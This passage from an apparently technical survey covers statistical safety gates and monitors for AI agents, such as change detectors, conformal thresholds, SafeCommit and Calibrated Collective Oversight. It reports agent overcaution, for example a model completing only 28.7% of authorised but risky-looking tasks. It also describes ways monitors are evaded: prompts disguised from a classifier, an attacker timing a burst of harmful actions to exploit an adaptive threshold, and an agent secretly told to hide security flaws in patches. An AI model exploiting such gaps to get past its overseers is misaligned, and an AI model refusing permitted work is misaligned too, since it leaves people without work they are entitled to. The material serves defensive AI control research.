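With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 steps. If 10% of proposals in a new regime are unsafe and the gate permits them, it would permit about four unsafe proposals during a 40-step delay. The slowest combination in the experiment, Llama Guard on prompts rewritten in Singlish, took 94 steps on average, during which the gate would permit about nine.

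Real changes may take longer to detect. Leong's streams switched all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is an unusually large change in scores. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the detector needed a share of at least 20% to succeed in 80% of runs, and at that share it took about 365 steps. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 steps. (Neither experiment measured whether the classifiers made more errors after the change.)

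False alarms were also more common on varied traffic. When harmless prompts came from five sources, including ordinary chat, code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the detector on the same mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the alarm threshold using traffic that resembles deployment. If the firm uses only invoices, the first batch of job applications could trigger a false alarm.

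A type of conformal martingale had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for every classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector. However, it missed many more changes. When changed prompts gradually rose to 20% of a simulated stream for Llama Guard, the martingale detected 13% of the changes and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector detected 97%. Leong compared every new score with the same fixed reference set, so the guarantee that limits false alarms at all times isn't proven for this version.

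An attack that fools the judge can also fool a detector using the judge's scores. When Leong added 22 harmful prompts that an attack had disguised from the DeBERTa classifier, a detector using DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A detector using Llama Guard's scores on the same prompts raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

### Estimating the mix of regimes

An operator can estimate how common each regime was over a period without determining which regime each proposal came from. One way is to adapt a method that Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola described in 2018 for estimating class frequencies after label shift. It corrects a classifier's output for its known error rates.

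Suppose a detector raises alerts on 90% of hostile proposals and 10% of ordinary ones. If a share π of proposals is hostile, the expected alert rate is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). An observed rate of 26% therefore implies that

π = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20.

Counting alerts would have put the hostile share at 26%, because some alerts are false.

When there are several regimes, the operator arranges the known rates in a confusion matrix that has a column for each regime and a row for each possible output. Multiplying this matrix by the regime shares gives the expected output rates, so the operator can estimate the shares by multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the observed rates.

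The estimate is more precise if the detector separates the regimes well. With 1,000 independent proposals, the 95% interval for the 20% estimate is about ±3.4 percentage points. For the weaker detector in the filter example, with alert rates of 40% and 5%, the interval would be about ±5.8 points.

The method assumes that each regime still produces alerts at its old rate. If a new email template raises the ordinary alert rate from 10% to 15%, a month with no hostile proposals would appear to have a hostile share of about 6%. Some of these errors are easy to notice. For example, an alert rate of 7% would imply a negative hostile share, so if the sample is large, at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong.

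The estimated shares can also supply the density ratios for reweighting a calibration set with regime labels, provided the distribution of cases within each regime hasn't changed.

### When several mixes fit the same data

Suppose the firm adds a third regime, work for foreign clients, in which the detector raises alerts on 50% of proposals because it often misreads Spanish. An overall alert rate of 26% could then mean either that 20% of proposals are hostile and the rest ordinary, or that 40% are for foreign clients and none are hostile. More alert data can't determine which is true.

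*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for this problem. It covers simulators that guide decisions such as how to stock vending machines, where the hidden regimes are levels of demand. For the firm, we can build a table with a column for each regime and a row for each observed rate, plus a row of ones because the regime shares must sum to 1. The data determine the shares, whatever they are, only if the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of regimes.

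With alert rates alone, the firm's table has three columns but only two rows:

| | Ordinary | Hostile | Foreign clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert rate | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Sum of shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The firm could add the share of emails in Spanish, which might be 5% in the first two regimes and 95% in the third. The rank would then be three. If 5% of all emails were in Spanish, the firm could conclude that the 26% alert rate came from hostile proposals, not foreign clients.

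An operator can calculate some totals even when the regimes' shares aren't identifiable. Suppose the joint harm rates in the three regimes are 1%, 9% and 5%, each a tenth of that regime's alert rate. The overall joint harm rate is then a tenth of the overall alert rate, which is 2.6% under either explanation.

The condition assumes that the list of regimes is complete and their rates are correct. Suppose a new regime produces alerts at 15% of steps, but the filter from the first example includes only the ordinary rate of 5% and the hostile rate of 40%. The filter will usually classify the new regime as ordinary, as it does for any alert rate below about 18%, while the estimated hostile share in the mix would be 29%. It is useful to run a change detector alongside the filter because it could show that neither description fits.

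Two regimes can also differ only in the results of actions that the agent never takes. If the gate blocks every transfer to a new recipient, the log can't show that the bank has started to reverse such transfers when the name and account don't match. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such cases a detector's chance of detecting a real change can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the probability of trying one of the affected actions. To detect the bank's new rule 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the firm would need at least a 75% chance of making one of these mismatched transfers during the monitoring period, and each attempt would be as risky as before if the bank's rule hadn't changed.

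Two regimes can produce the same observations but differ in which actions are safe. This can happen when the payment tool switches from pence to pounds. Such regimes have identical columns in the table, so no filter, change detector or mix estimate based on those observations can distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues' method, which builds sets of plausible hidden values, would include both regimes or exclude both. The gate needs other information to tell them apart, such as the tool's version number.

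## What should the gate permit while the regime is uncertain?

The payment tool's version number would show whether it reads amounts in pence or pounds, but the assistant may propose a payment before anyone has checked. In that case, the gate can assume the most likely regime, average the risk over all the regimes, or permit only actions that are safe in every regime still plausible.

### Three rules on one example

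Suppose the building firm's assistant is in one of three regimes. In the ordinary regime, nothing is wrong. In the hostile regime, the assistant has read an email with planted instructions. In the pounds regime, the payment tool reads amounts in pounds while the assistant still writes them in pence. The firm puts the probabilities at 80%, 15% and 5%, and wants the gate to permit an action only if the chance that the action is unsafe is at most 2%.

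| Proposed action | Ordinary (80%) | Hostile (15%) | Pounds (5%) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save a draft for the user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply to a regular client | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Email the spreadsheet to the new bookkeeper | 1% | 30% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Pay an invoice | 0.5% | 1.5% | 100% | 5.6% |

A gate that acts on the most likely regime permits all four actions, because none has a risk above 1% in ordinary work. But if the tool has switched to pounds, the firm then pays 100 times the invoice. A gate that averages the risk across regimes permits the draft and the reply. A gate that requires an action to be safe in every regime permits only the draft.

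The averaging rule permits replies although their risk in the hostile regime is 6%, three times the limit. It would block them once the probability of the hostile regime rose above 27%, so it protects the firm during an attack only if that probability rises quickly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares averaging to a vote among experts, one of whom has the correct theory. The others can outvote that expert and approve a harmful action. Using the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts avoids this error, but the gate then blocks more harmless actions.

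### What averaging needs from the probabilities

The weighted average is the true risk if two conditions hold. First, the regime probabilities must be calibrated, so that among all the steps where the gate puts the probability of the hostile regime at 15%, 15% are hostile. Second, the risks in the table must be correct for those steps, not just for each regime as a whole.

A weaker condition, decision calibration, can be enough. It requires forecasts to be right on average among cases that lead to the same decision. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a decision-maker knows only that the forecasts meet this condition, acting on them as if they were true is the best worst-case policy. For example, if the gate permits replies at 1,000 steps and its probability that a step is hostile averages 12% across them, about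 120 of those steps must be hostile. An operator with some regime labels can test this.

If the forecasts have a weaker guarantee than decision calibration, the best policy assumes the most harmful probabilities the guarantee allows and acts on them. With no guarantee, it ignores the forecasts and chooses the action with the best worst case. In tests on two datasets, a cautious rule of this kind did better than trusting the forecasts when the distribution had shifted, and only slightly worse when it had not.

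In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) average over regimes during calibration. They weight the calibration cases from each regime by that regime's predicted probability and set one threshold on the weighted cases. The coverage guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, or if, in every mix of regimes that deployment might bring, they are right on average among cases with the same prediction. Even the second condition is demanding during an attack, because in a week when every proposal is hostile, the classifier would have to give the hostile regime a probability of 100% for each one.

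The choice of rule also depends on what the operator wants. Kiyani and colleagues explain that calibrated probabilities suit a decision-maker who wants the best average result, while prediction sets suit one who wants a high probability of avoiding a bad result.

### Why the intersection errs with probability at most α + β

The third rule can use a separately calibrated gate for each regime. Let R be the set of regimes that are still plausible, and let A_r be the set of actions that the gate for regime r would permit. The combined gate permits exactly the actions in the intersection of the sets A_r over all r in R.

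It can permit an unsafe action in two ways. R may leave out the true regime, which happens with probability at most β. If R contains the true regime, every permitted action also belongs to that regime's own permitted set, so that regime's gate must have made an error too. This happens with probability at most α. Adding the two gives

P(the gate permits an unsafe action) ≤ α + β.

The bound holds however the two errors depend on each other, and it doesn't grow with the number of regimes. With α and β both at 1%, the total is at most 2%. For guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, the firm needs at least 99 cases from each regime. The same cases can serve both purposes if they have both safety and regime labels.

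The limit β should hold within each regime, since a 5% average would let the gate leave out the pounds regime every time. The argument works when the error rate is joint harm or the chance that a permitted set contains any unsafe action. For the miss rate, β must hold among unsafe proposals, which may be the ones whose regime is hardest to recognise. It doesn't work for selective risk, because the intersection may remove safe actions and leave the unsafe ones.

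If all the regimes use the same judge and differ only in their thresholds, taking the intersection means applying the strictest threshold among the plausible regimes. With thresholds of 0.25 for ordinary work and 0.10 for the hostile regime, the gate uses 0.10 as long as the hostile regime is plausible.

Robotics and control researchers use a similar rule without statistics. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a component tracks the set of states the system could be in, and a shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the model of the system covers every possible transition, the set always contains the true state, so β is zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained behind such a shield could stay safe after its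 removal, and suggested eventually switching off a shield that is too conservative.

A worst-case rule can be useless when the set of plausible theories is large. Bengio and colleagues compared such a rule with averaging in 10,000 runs of a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and "died" if a reward was too high. With a large set, the worst-case rule rejected almost every action. With a medium-sized set, it performed much like averaging, and sometimes had more deaths and lower rewards. The worst-case rule is therefore not always safer than averaging, since the set may be too small to include the true theory.

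### SafeCommit

*SafeCommit*, by Mayur Akewar and Ravi Ranjan, combines the intersection rule with checks that narrow down the possibilities. Its "worlds" are possible states of affairs that differ in which actions are safe. In their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and email a completion note. The agent's memory contains a record that the folder is disposable and another that the recipient is approved. Three worlds fit the evidence:

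| World | Action it makes unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| Both records are correct | None |
| The folder now holds shared results | Deleting the folder |
| The recipient record is out of date or planted | Sending the note |

For now, the second world blocks the deletion and the third blocks the email. Checking who owns the folder, and whether its path now leads somewhere else, could rule out the second world. Looking up the recipient in a current directory could rule out the third. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not rule out either.

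The system first lists candidate worlds and removes any that contradict firm evidence, such as an expired permission. It scores the rest by how badly they fit the age and source of the records, the tool results and the policy. A conformal threshold on this score keeps the true world in the set with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system then merges worlds that agree on which actions are safe, so three candidate actions produce at most eight groups to compare.

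The agent may take any action that is safe in every remaining world. If there is none, the system looks for a check with few side effects, such as reading a file's metadata or doing a dry run. It estimates how much each check would shrink the set of worlds that block an action, and divides this by the resources the check uses. In the building firm's example, reading the payment tool's version number could unblock the invoice payment but would not help with the spreadsheet, which only the hostile regime blocks.

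The answer to a check has to come from a source that an attacker doesn't control. If the assistant emails the new address to ask whether it belongs to the bookkeeper, an impostor will say yes.

### What the simulator results support

Akewar and Ranjan tested the system in a simulator with outdated, conflicting and planted records and changed permissions. Each episode had three actions and three to six worlds. The target for unsafe actions was 5%. They repeated the test ten times, each with 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 for evaluation.

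| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken | Checks per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the best-supported world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Requiring safety in every world greatly reduced unsafe actions, but without checks the agent took no action in more than half of the episodes. Allowing one check raised task completion to 95.1%. Much of the improvement over acting on one world seems to come from checking anything at all, because one random check reduced unsafe actions to 4.8%. Choosing the check carefully mattered most when records conflicted. In those cases, 8.2% of actions were unsafe with random checks, compared with 1.2% with *SafeCommit*.

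The simulator contains no language model. It also provides the exact safety of every action in every world, so the α in the bound above is zero. The bound for a real gate would have to include its judge's errors.

The β in the bound also has two parts, the chance that the calibrated threshold removes the true world and the chance that the system never listed it. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The agent still acted in every episode, so nothing in its behaviour showed that a world was missing. Rates of at most 1% for judge errors, 5% for calibration removing the true world and 2% for the list omitting it give a total bound of 8%.

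Adding more worlds to the list leaves fewer out but also gives the gate more reasons to block. If the list included even one far-fetched world in which every action is unsafe, and no check could rule that world out, the gate would block everything.

Calibrating the set of plausible regimes also requires past cases whose true regime is known. The firm therefore needs regime labels for calibration instead of during deployment. Those labels may be easier to obtain, because a later audit can establish facts that weren't available to the gate at the time, such as which version of the tool was running. The firm can also plant instructions itself and record when it did so, but a threshold calibrated on those cases may not suit real attacks.

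### Keeping the true regime through repeated checks

A 95% guarantee for one set of worlds doesn't automatically cover a series of sets. If the system rebuilds the set after each of two checks, it uses three sets in total, and the probability that at least one excludes the true world could be as high as 15%. The proof in *SafeCommit* assumes that the set has the required coverage when the system stops checking. The simulator couldn't test this assumption because its checks were always correct and never ruled out the true world.

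If the likelihood of each observation in each regime is known, the gate can use a rule from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). The gate starts with a probability for each regime and updates it by Bayes' rule. It drops a regime only when that regime's probability falls to at most β times its starting value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the chance of ever dropping the true regime is at most β, however often the gate checks. The starting probabilities can be wrong, provided none is zero.

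Suppose the hostile regime starts with a probability of 10%, β is 5%, and the detector raises alerts on 5% of ordinary steps and 40% of hostile ones. The gate drops the hostile regime when its probability falls to 0.5%, which takes seven steps without an alert. A gate that dropped any regime below 5% would drop it after two. In the hostile regime, the first two steps pass without an alert 36% of the time, and the first seven 2.8% of the time.

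The rule assumes the regime stays the same throughout an episode. If the assistant reads a planted instruction halfway through, the earlier quiet steps are not evidence about its current regime. The firm could restart the calculation each time the assistant opens outside mail, but each restart adds another β to the total error.

Sometimes an operator can simulate a regime but can't calculate how likely an observation is in it. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) handles this case by simulating fresh observations from each candidate regime at every step. It scores the real and simulated observations with the same formula, then divides the real observation's score by the average of all the scores. If the candidate is the true regime, this ratio averages 1. The method multiplies the ratios over time and drops the candidate when the product reaches 1/β. With β at 5%, the limit is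 20, so five ratios of 2 in a row are enough to drop a candidate.

The guarantee holds for any positive scoring formula chosen before the observation arrives, though a poor formula takes longer to rule out false candidates. The guarantee also requires independent observations and an accurate simulation of each candidate. One test used real model replies to check which language model a provider was serving. The method suits regimes defined by a model or tool version because the version often stays the same for many episodes. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses related methods to build prediction sets that remain valid when the data determine the stopping time.

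### Switching to a prepared policy

An operator who can't list the regimes can prepare a cautious policy and switch to it when uncertainty rises. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simulated car with one policy trained for speed and another trained only to avoid collisions. A model forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be, and a margin around the forecast widens when recent forecasts have been wrong. The car switches to the cautious policy when the forecast plus the margin passes a fixed limit.

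Huang and colleagues trained both policies at speeds of up to 30 metres per second and tested them at up to 50. The fast policy averaged 13.3 seconds before a collision or the 40-second limit, while the switching policy averaged 34.9. The switching policy drove at about 25 metres per second, compared with 36 for the fast policy. A policy trained to use the margin directly lasted only 20.1 seconds, possibly because the margin was always small during training, so the policy never learned how to respond to a large one.

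The guarantee covers the long-run share of wrong forecasts, not collisions. It requires that the cautious policy eventually brings the error rate below the target, and that each forecast can soon be checked. The building firm could switch from its normal gate to one that only lets the assistant save drafts. But the firm may not discover for weeks that an email went to the wrong person, and while the assistant only saves drafts, it produces no new evidence that sending is safe again.

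### Choosing a default

If no proposed action is safe in every plausible regime and no further check would help, the gate needs a default. Akewar and Ranjan suggest deferring the decision when new evidence is likely to arrive, escalating when the agent lacks authority, and abstaining when no acceptable action exists.

Suppose the firm's tax payment is due at midnight and the gate still can't rule out the pounds regime. Waiting would then also do harm. The assistant could ask the user, or first pay one penny. If the tool reads the amount in pounds, the firm loses at most £1 and the receipt shows the error. If neither option is available, the firm has to compare the late-payment penalty with the risk of paying 100 times too much. The α + β bound covers only actions that the gate permits, so it doesn't include any harm from the default.

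Asking the user too often is also risky. At the 52.8% fallback rate in the simulator without checks, a firm with 1,000 proposals a month would have to answer 528 questions. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most consequential alerts without proper review. Their gate model therefore chooses between executing, asking and refusing for each action, and an operator can make it more or less cautious by adjusting a single threshold, without retraining.

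Refusing whenever something looks risky also has a drawback, because it can leave authorised work undone. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents on both authorised and unauthorised tasks, which can look either routine or risky. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. *AgentBoundary* also tests adding a module that, just before each action, reviews the evidence gathered during the task. Across ten agent configurations, the module raised completion of authorised tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points. It also raised safety on unauthorised tasks that looked routine by an average of 5.4 points, though safety fell in two of the ten configurations.

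If the evidence rules out every regime on the gate's list, the gate should block the action or escalate, as with an empty prediction set, because every action is trivially "safe in every plausible regime" when no plausible regimes remain. The α + β bound already counts these cases as errors, but the gate can detect them, unlike most errors the bound covers, and report that the list is incomplete or the evidence is wrong.

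## Can a gate keep its guarantee by updating as it runs?

If its list of regimes is incomplete or its judge is worse than expected, a gate will permit some harmful actions. It can use the outcomes of these actions to adjust its threshold while the agent works. Some updating rules keep the long-run error rate near a target without assuming anything about the distribution of cases. Their guarantees therefore cover unlabelled regimes, attacks and agents that react to being blocked, but only if the gate receives feedback on the outcomes of its decisions.

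### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. The gate still computes its threshold from labelled scores, but it replaces the fixed target α with a working target α_t that changes after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the gate made an error in round t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. If an error means permitting an unsafe action, the rule controls the joint harm rate. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.02, each error-free round raises the working target by 0.2 percentage points, and each error lowers it by 1.8 points, enough to cancel nine error-free rounds.

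El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, restate the long-run bound. After T rounds, the error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the working target starts at 10%, this is 0.92/20 after 1,000 rounds, so the average is within 4.6 points of the target.

The proof uses only the update rule. If the working target falls below 0, the gate blocks everything and makes no errors, so the working target rises. If it goes above 1, the prediction set becomes empty and always misses, which brings the working target back down. The working target therefore stays within a bounded range, which limits the gap between the number of errors and αT.

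For a gate, only the half of this argument that limits harm holds. The other half fails because permitting everything does no harm when every proposal is safe, so the gate may make far fewer errors than the target allows. The half that holds gives a tighter bound, under which the error rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 0.6 points in this example.

If each round is a whole episode, as in whole-episode calibration, the same rule bounds the share of unsafe episodes.

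### How an average can hide a burst of harm

Suppose the building firm's assistant makes 450 harmless proposals in a row. The working target climbs from 10% to 100%, so the gate permits everything. An attacker who knows the rule can wait for this point, and the gate can then permit 56 harmful actions in a row before the working target falls below zero. Those 56 actions are still only 11% of all 506 rounds.

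The gate doesn't keep blocking everything either, because it counts each blocked action as a round without an error. During a long attack, it starts permitting actions again after a few rounds and can permit about one harmful action in every ten, which is the target rate.

The operator can limit such bursts by capping the working target. With a cap of 10%, the gate can permit at most 6 harmful actions in a row, however long the quiet period before the attack. The upper bound on the average still holds, because a cap only makes the gate stricter. El Halabi and Brandt also recommend looking at short periods, and report the largest gap between the error rate and the target in any window of 100 or 250 rounds.

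The step size involves a similar trade-off, since a larger step makes the threshold react faster but fluctuate more. El Halabi and Brandt assume that regimes follow a stable random process and bound the average squared gap between each round's error probability and the target. The step size that minimises this bound is √(2d), where d is the average change per round in the ideal working target. If the ideal target jumps by 10 percentage points once every 500 rounds, d is 0.0002 and the formula gives a step size of 0.02. If it jumps every 50 rounds, the step size rises to about 0.06.

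An operator who doesn't know d can use DtACI, a later version that runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well. Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use it for robots in *AdaptNC*, and say they don't expect to meet the coverage target at all times during a shift.

### A test on token costs

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) tested adaptive conformal inference for a gate that limits an agent's token use. The gate forecasts how many tokens an action will use, adds a safety margin, and permits the action if the total fits the remaining budget.

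Besanson's test replayed token counts from public chat logs without running an agent. Besanson calibrated the margin on short conversations and applied it to long ones, aiming to cover the actual token count 90% of the time. A fixed margin covered it 98.8% of the time, so the gate would have rejected actions that fit the token budget. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.02 lowered coverage to 90.0%. The close match is expected, because over the test's 29,314 cases the theoretical bound alone keeps average coverage within 0.16 points of the target.

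Cost is also much easier to control this way than harm, because the exact token count is available as soon as an action finishes, while harm can take weeks to discover. A bound on cost gives no guarantee about harm, and Besanson notes that a perfectly cheap agent can be unsafe.

### Adjusting the decision directly

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no calibration set because it adjusts the decision rule itself. For a gate that permits scores below λ, the update is

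λ_{t+1} = λ_t − η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the loss in round t, between 0 and 1, and η is the step size. With a 2% target and η = 0.05, each harmless round raises the threshold by 0.001 and each harmful one lowers it by 0.049.

The method requires a setting strict enough to prevent all losses. A threshold of zero does this if blocking is harmless. If λ starts at 0.2, the average loss after T rounds exceeds the target by at most (0.2/0.05 + 1)/T, which is 0.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

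Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to agents that choose among several candidate actions. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, one candidate is always a cautious default, such as asking the user. Several weaker models, called overseers, score every candidate. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the default's score. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

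utility − c × penalty,

where c is a level of caution that rises after a loss and falls slowly otherwise. Suppose the firm's assistant has these options:

| Action | Utility | Penalty | Value at c = 0.5 | Value at c = 0.8 | Value at c = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the whole spreadsheet | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Send it without the last sheet | 8 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
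| Ask the user (default) | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

As c rises, the assistant switches from the whole spreadsheet to the shortened one, and then to asking.

Let c* be the level of caution at which the agent always takes the default. If c starts at zero and is updated with step size η, the average loss after T rounds exceeds the target α by at most (c*/η + 1)/T, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The value of c* depends on how heavily the overseers penalize harmful actions. If a harmful action has 4 more units of utility than the default and a penalty of 2, c must reach 2 to rule it out. If the penalty is only 0.1, c must reach 40. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, this raises the allowed excess from about 2 percentage points to about 40. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, no level of caution rules it out and the guarantee fails.

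### How much the overseers contributed

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. For each task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with different limits on how long it could work. The least thorough patch was the default. In half of the tasks on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each given the patch and four random files.

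| Method | Deployed patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The share of flawed patches stayed close to each target or below it. But the update rule pushes the loss rate towards the target whether the overseers are good or bad, so their quality mainly affects how many tasks the agent solves. At the 5% target, the agent solved 7 more tasks than with the default alone and deployed 15 flawed patches. An operator without overseers could choose the most thorough patch in a random 9% of tasks and the default in the rest. On average, this would deploy flawed patches in 5% of tasks and solve about 13.5%,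 only two or three tasks fewer than with overseers.

The update rule did help in another test, where the share of tasks with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The rate of flawed patches stayed within about 2 points of the target, whereas it rose far above the target under a majority vote with its own adaptive threshold.

In these tests, the update rule received the true loss after every task, because the experimenters knew which patches contained a planted flaw. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true labels are often sparse in practice and that a limit on the long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophic events.

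### Certifying a threshold before using it

With the rules above, we learn that a threshold is too loose when the gate permits harmful actions. An e-process can instead collect evidence about a threshold before the gate uses it. The e-process is the same kind of running score that change detectors use, but here a high score indicates that the threshold is safe.

Suppose the firm wants the selective risk to be below 5%. A reviewer labels each proposal that scores below a candidate threshold. The running score starts at 1, and each label multiplies it by

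1 − b(x − 0.05),

where x is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, and b is the size of the bet. With b = 0.5, a safe action multiplies the score by 1.025 and an unsafe one multiplies it by 0.525.

If exactly 5% of the actions are unsafe, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525, which equals 1. If more are unsafe, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the score of a threshold that is too loose throughout has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The firm can therefore certify the threshold with 95% confidence once the score reaches 20. This takes 122 safe actions if none are unsafe, and about 26 more for each unsafe one.

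A larger bet can certify a threshold sooner, but each unsafe action then lowers the score more. With the largest allowed bet, 1/0.95, the score reaches 20 after 59 safe actions, as many as the exact binomial bound requires, but a single unsafe action permanently reduces it to zero. With b = 0.5, certification takes about 170 actions if 1% are unsafe and about 650 if 3% are. If 4% are unsafe, the threshold still meets the firm's limit, but the score tends to shrink, so the firm would need a smaller bet to certify it.

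### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, build a gate from such tests. Their main example is a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions and keeps learning from local data. A contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail a set of automatic checks. The hospital has to meet this limit on its own stream of answers at all times, so an average over hospitals or over a long period isn't enough. Khosravi and Huo distinguish four types of validity:

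| Type | When the guarantee holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-horizon | For one threshold, set once from a calibration set, with high probability | Exact binomial bound |
| Long-run average | Over a long enough run | Adaptive conformal inference |
| Marginal-time | At any single time, on average over possible runs | Barber and colleagues' weights for older cases |
| Anytime-pathwise | At every time in the current run, with high probability | E-process |

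The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. An answer counts towards every threshold that would release it. The gate uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until it has certified one. The size of the bet depends on the results so far.

Testing 15 thresholds requires a correction. The simplest version of the method divides half of the allowed error probability among the thresholds, so if the total is 5%, each score must reach 600 instead of 20. With a bet of 0.5, this takes 260 safe answers in a row.

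The main theorem bounds the selective risk. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every time at once,

selective risk ≤ α + ν + c₁√(K/N) + c₂K/N.

N is the number of answers released, and K equals ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e), which grows very slowly with N. The drift term ν is an allowance for deterioration, averaged over the released answers. The theorem doesn't specify the constants c₁ and c₂, so an operator can't compute a limit from it directly. If c₁ were 1 and δ were 5%, the square-root term would be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 releases and 2.3 after 10,000. For a 5% target, the guarantee is therefore weak early in a run, when the hospital most needs it.

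### When a certificate goes out of date

The theorem doesn't require exchangeability, but it does require that the drift allowance be at least as large as the actual deterioration, and that the loosest safe threshold not become stricter between restarts. An attack that begins after certification can violate both conditions.

A second version of the method discards all certificates at times fixed in advance and starts again. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate change, and estimate that certification then takes about 100 to 400 rounds. Each new period gets a smaller share of the allowed error. With 15 thresholds, a total error of 5% and a bet of 0.5, the first period needs 252 safe answers in a row and the tenth needs 438. The gate blocks more with each restart, and it can still use an outdated threshold between restarts.

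The largest set of tests replayed eight question sets in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with six target failure rates and ten repetitions each, for 480 streams in total. The observed failure rate never exceeded the target. A version of conformal risk control also had no violations, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and target. With Barber and colleagues' weighted method, the failure rate exceeded the target in 142 streams.

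For the main comparison, Khosravi and Huo used the lowest target at which at least one offline method released any answers. These targets ranged from 5% to 25%, and their method released an average of 52.7% of answers. On the mathematics questions, with a 5% target, it released 71.7%, of which 2.6% were wrong. On US medical exam questions, with a 20% target, it released 39.4%, of which 11.4% were wrong.

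Sixteen further tests used deliberately difficult question orders. The method had no violations in these 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 tests, although according to the paper's abstract it released answers in all of them. In five tests where the model kept learning between rounds, the method had no violations and released at least half of the answers, with targets from 15% to 40%. These results are better evidence that the method avoids violations under change than that it is useful, and they concern answers to questions, not actions with lasting effects.

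### What a blocked action can't show

If the gate blocks an email, the firm never sees what the email would have done. How much this matters depends on the error rate and the method:

| Method | Outcomes it needs | Needs labels for blocked actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive conformal inference, joint harm | Every permitted action | No |
| Adaptive conformal inference, miss rate | Every unsafe proposal | Yes |
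| Calibrated Collective Oversight | Every action taken | No |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Every proposal, or a random sample | Yes, to certify a looser threshold |

A blocked action has a joint-harm loss of zero whether or not it was unsafe, so it needs no label. Calculating the miss rate, however, requires knowing how many unsafe proposals the gate blocked. If only permitted actions are labelled, every proposal known to be unsafe is one the gate missed, so its miss rate appears to be 100%.

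Conformal Selective Acting runs its automatic checks, which Khosravi and Huo call the verifier, on withheld answers too. Without those results, the gate would get no new evidence about thresholds looser than the current one. Its guarantee would still hold, but it couldn't loosen its threshold, and if it started with no certified threshold, it would never release anything.

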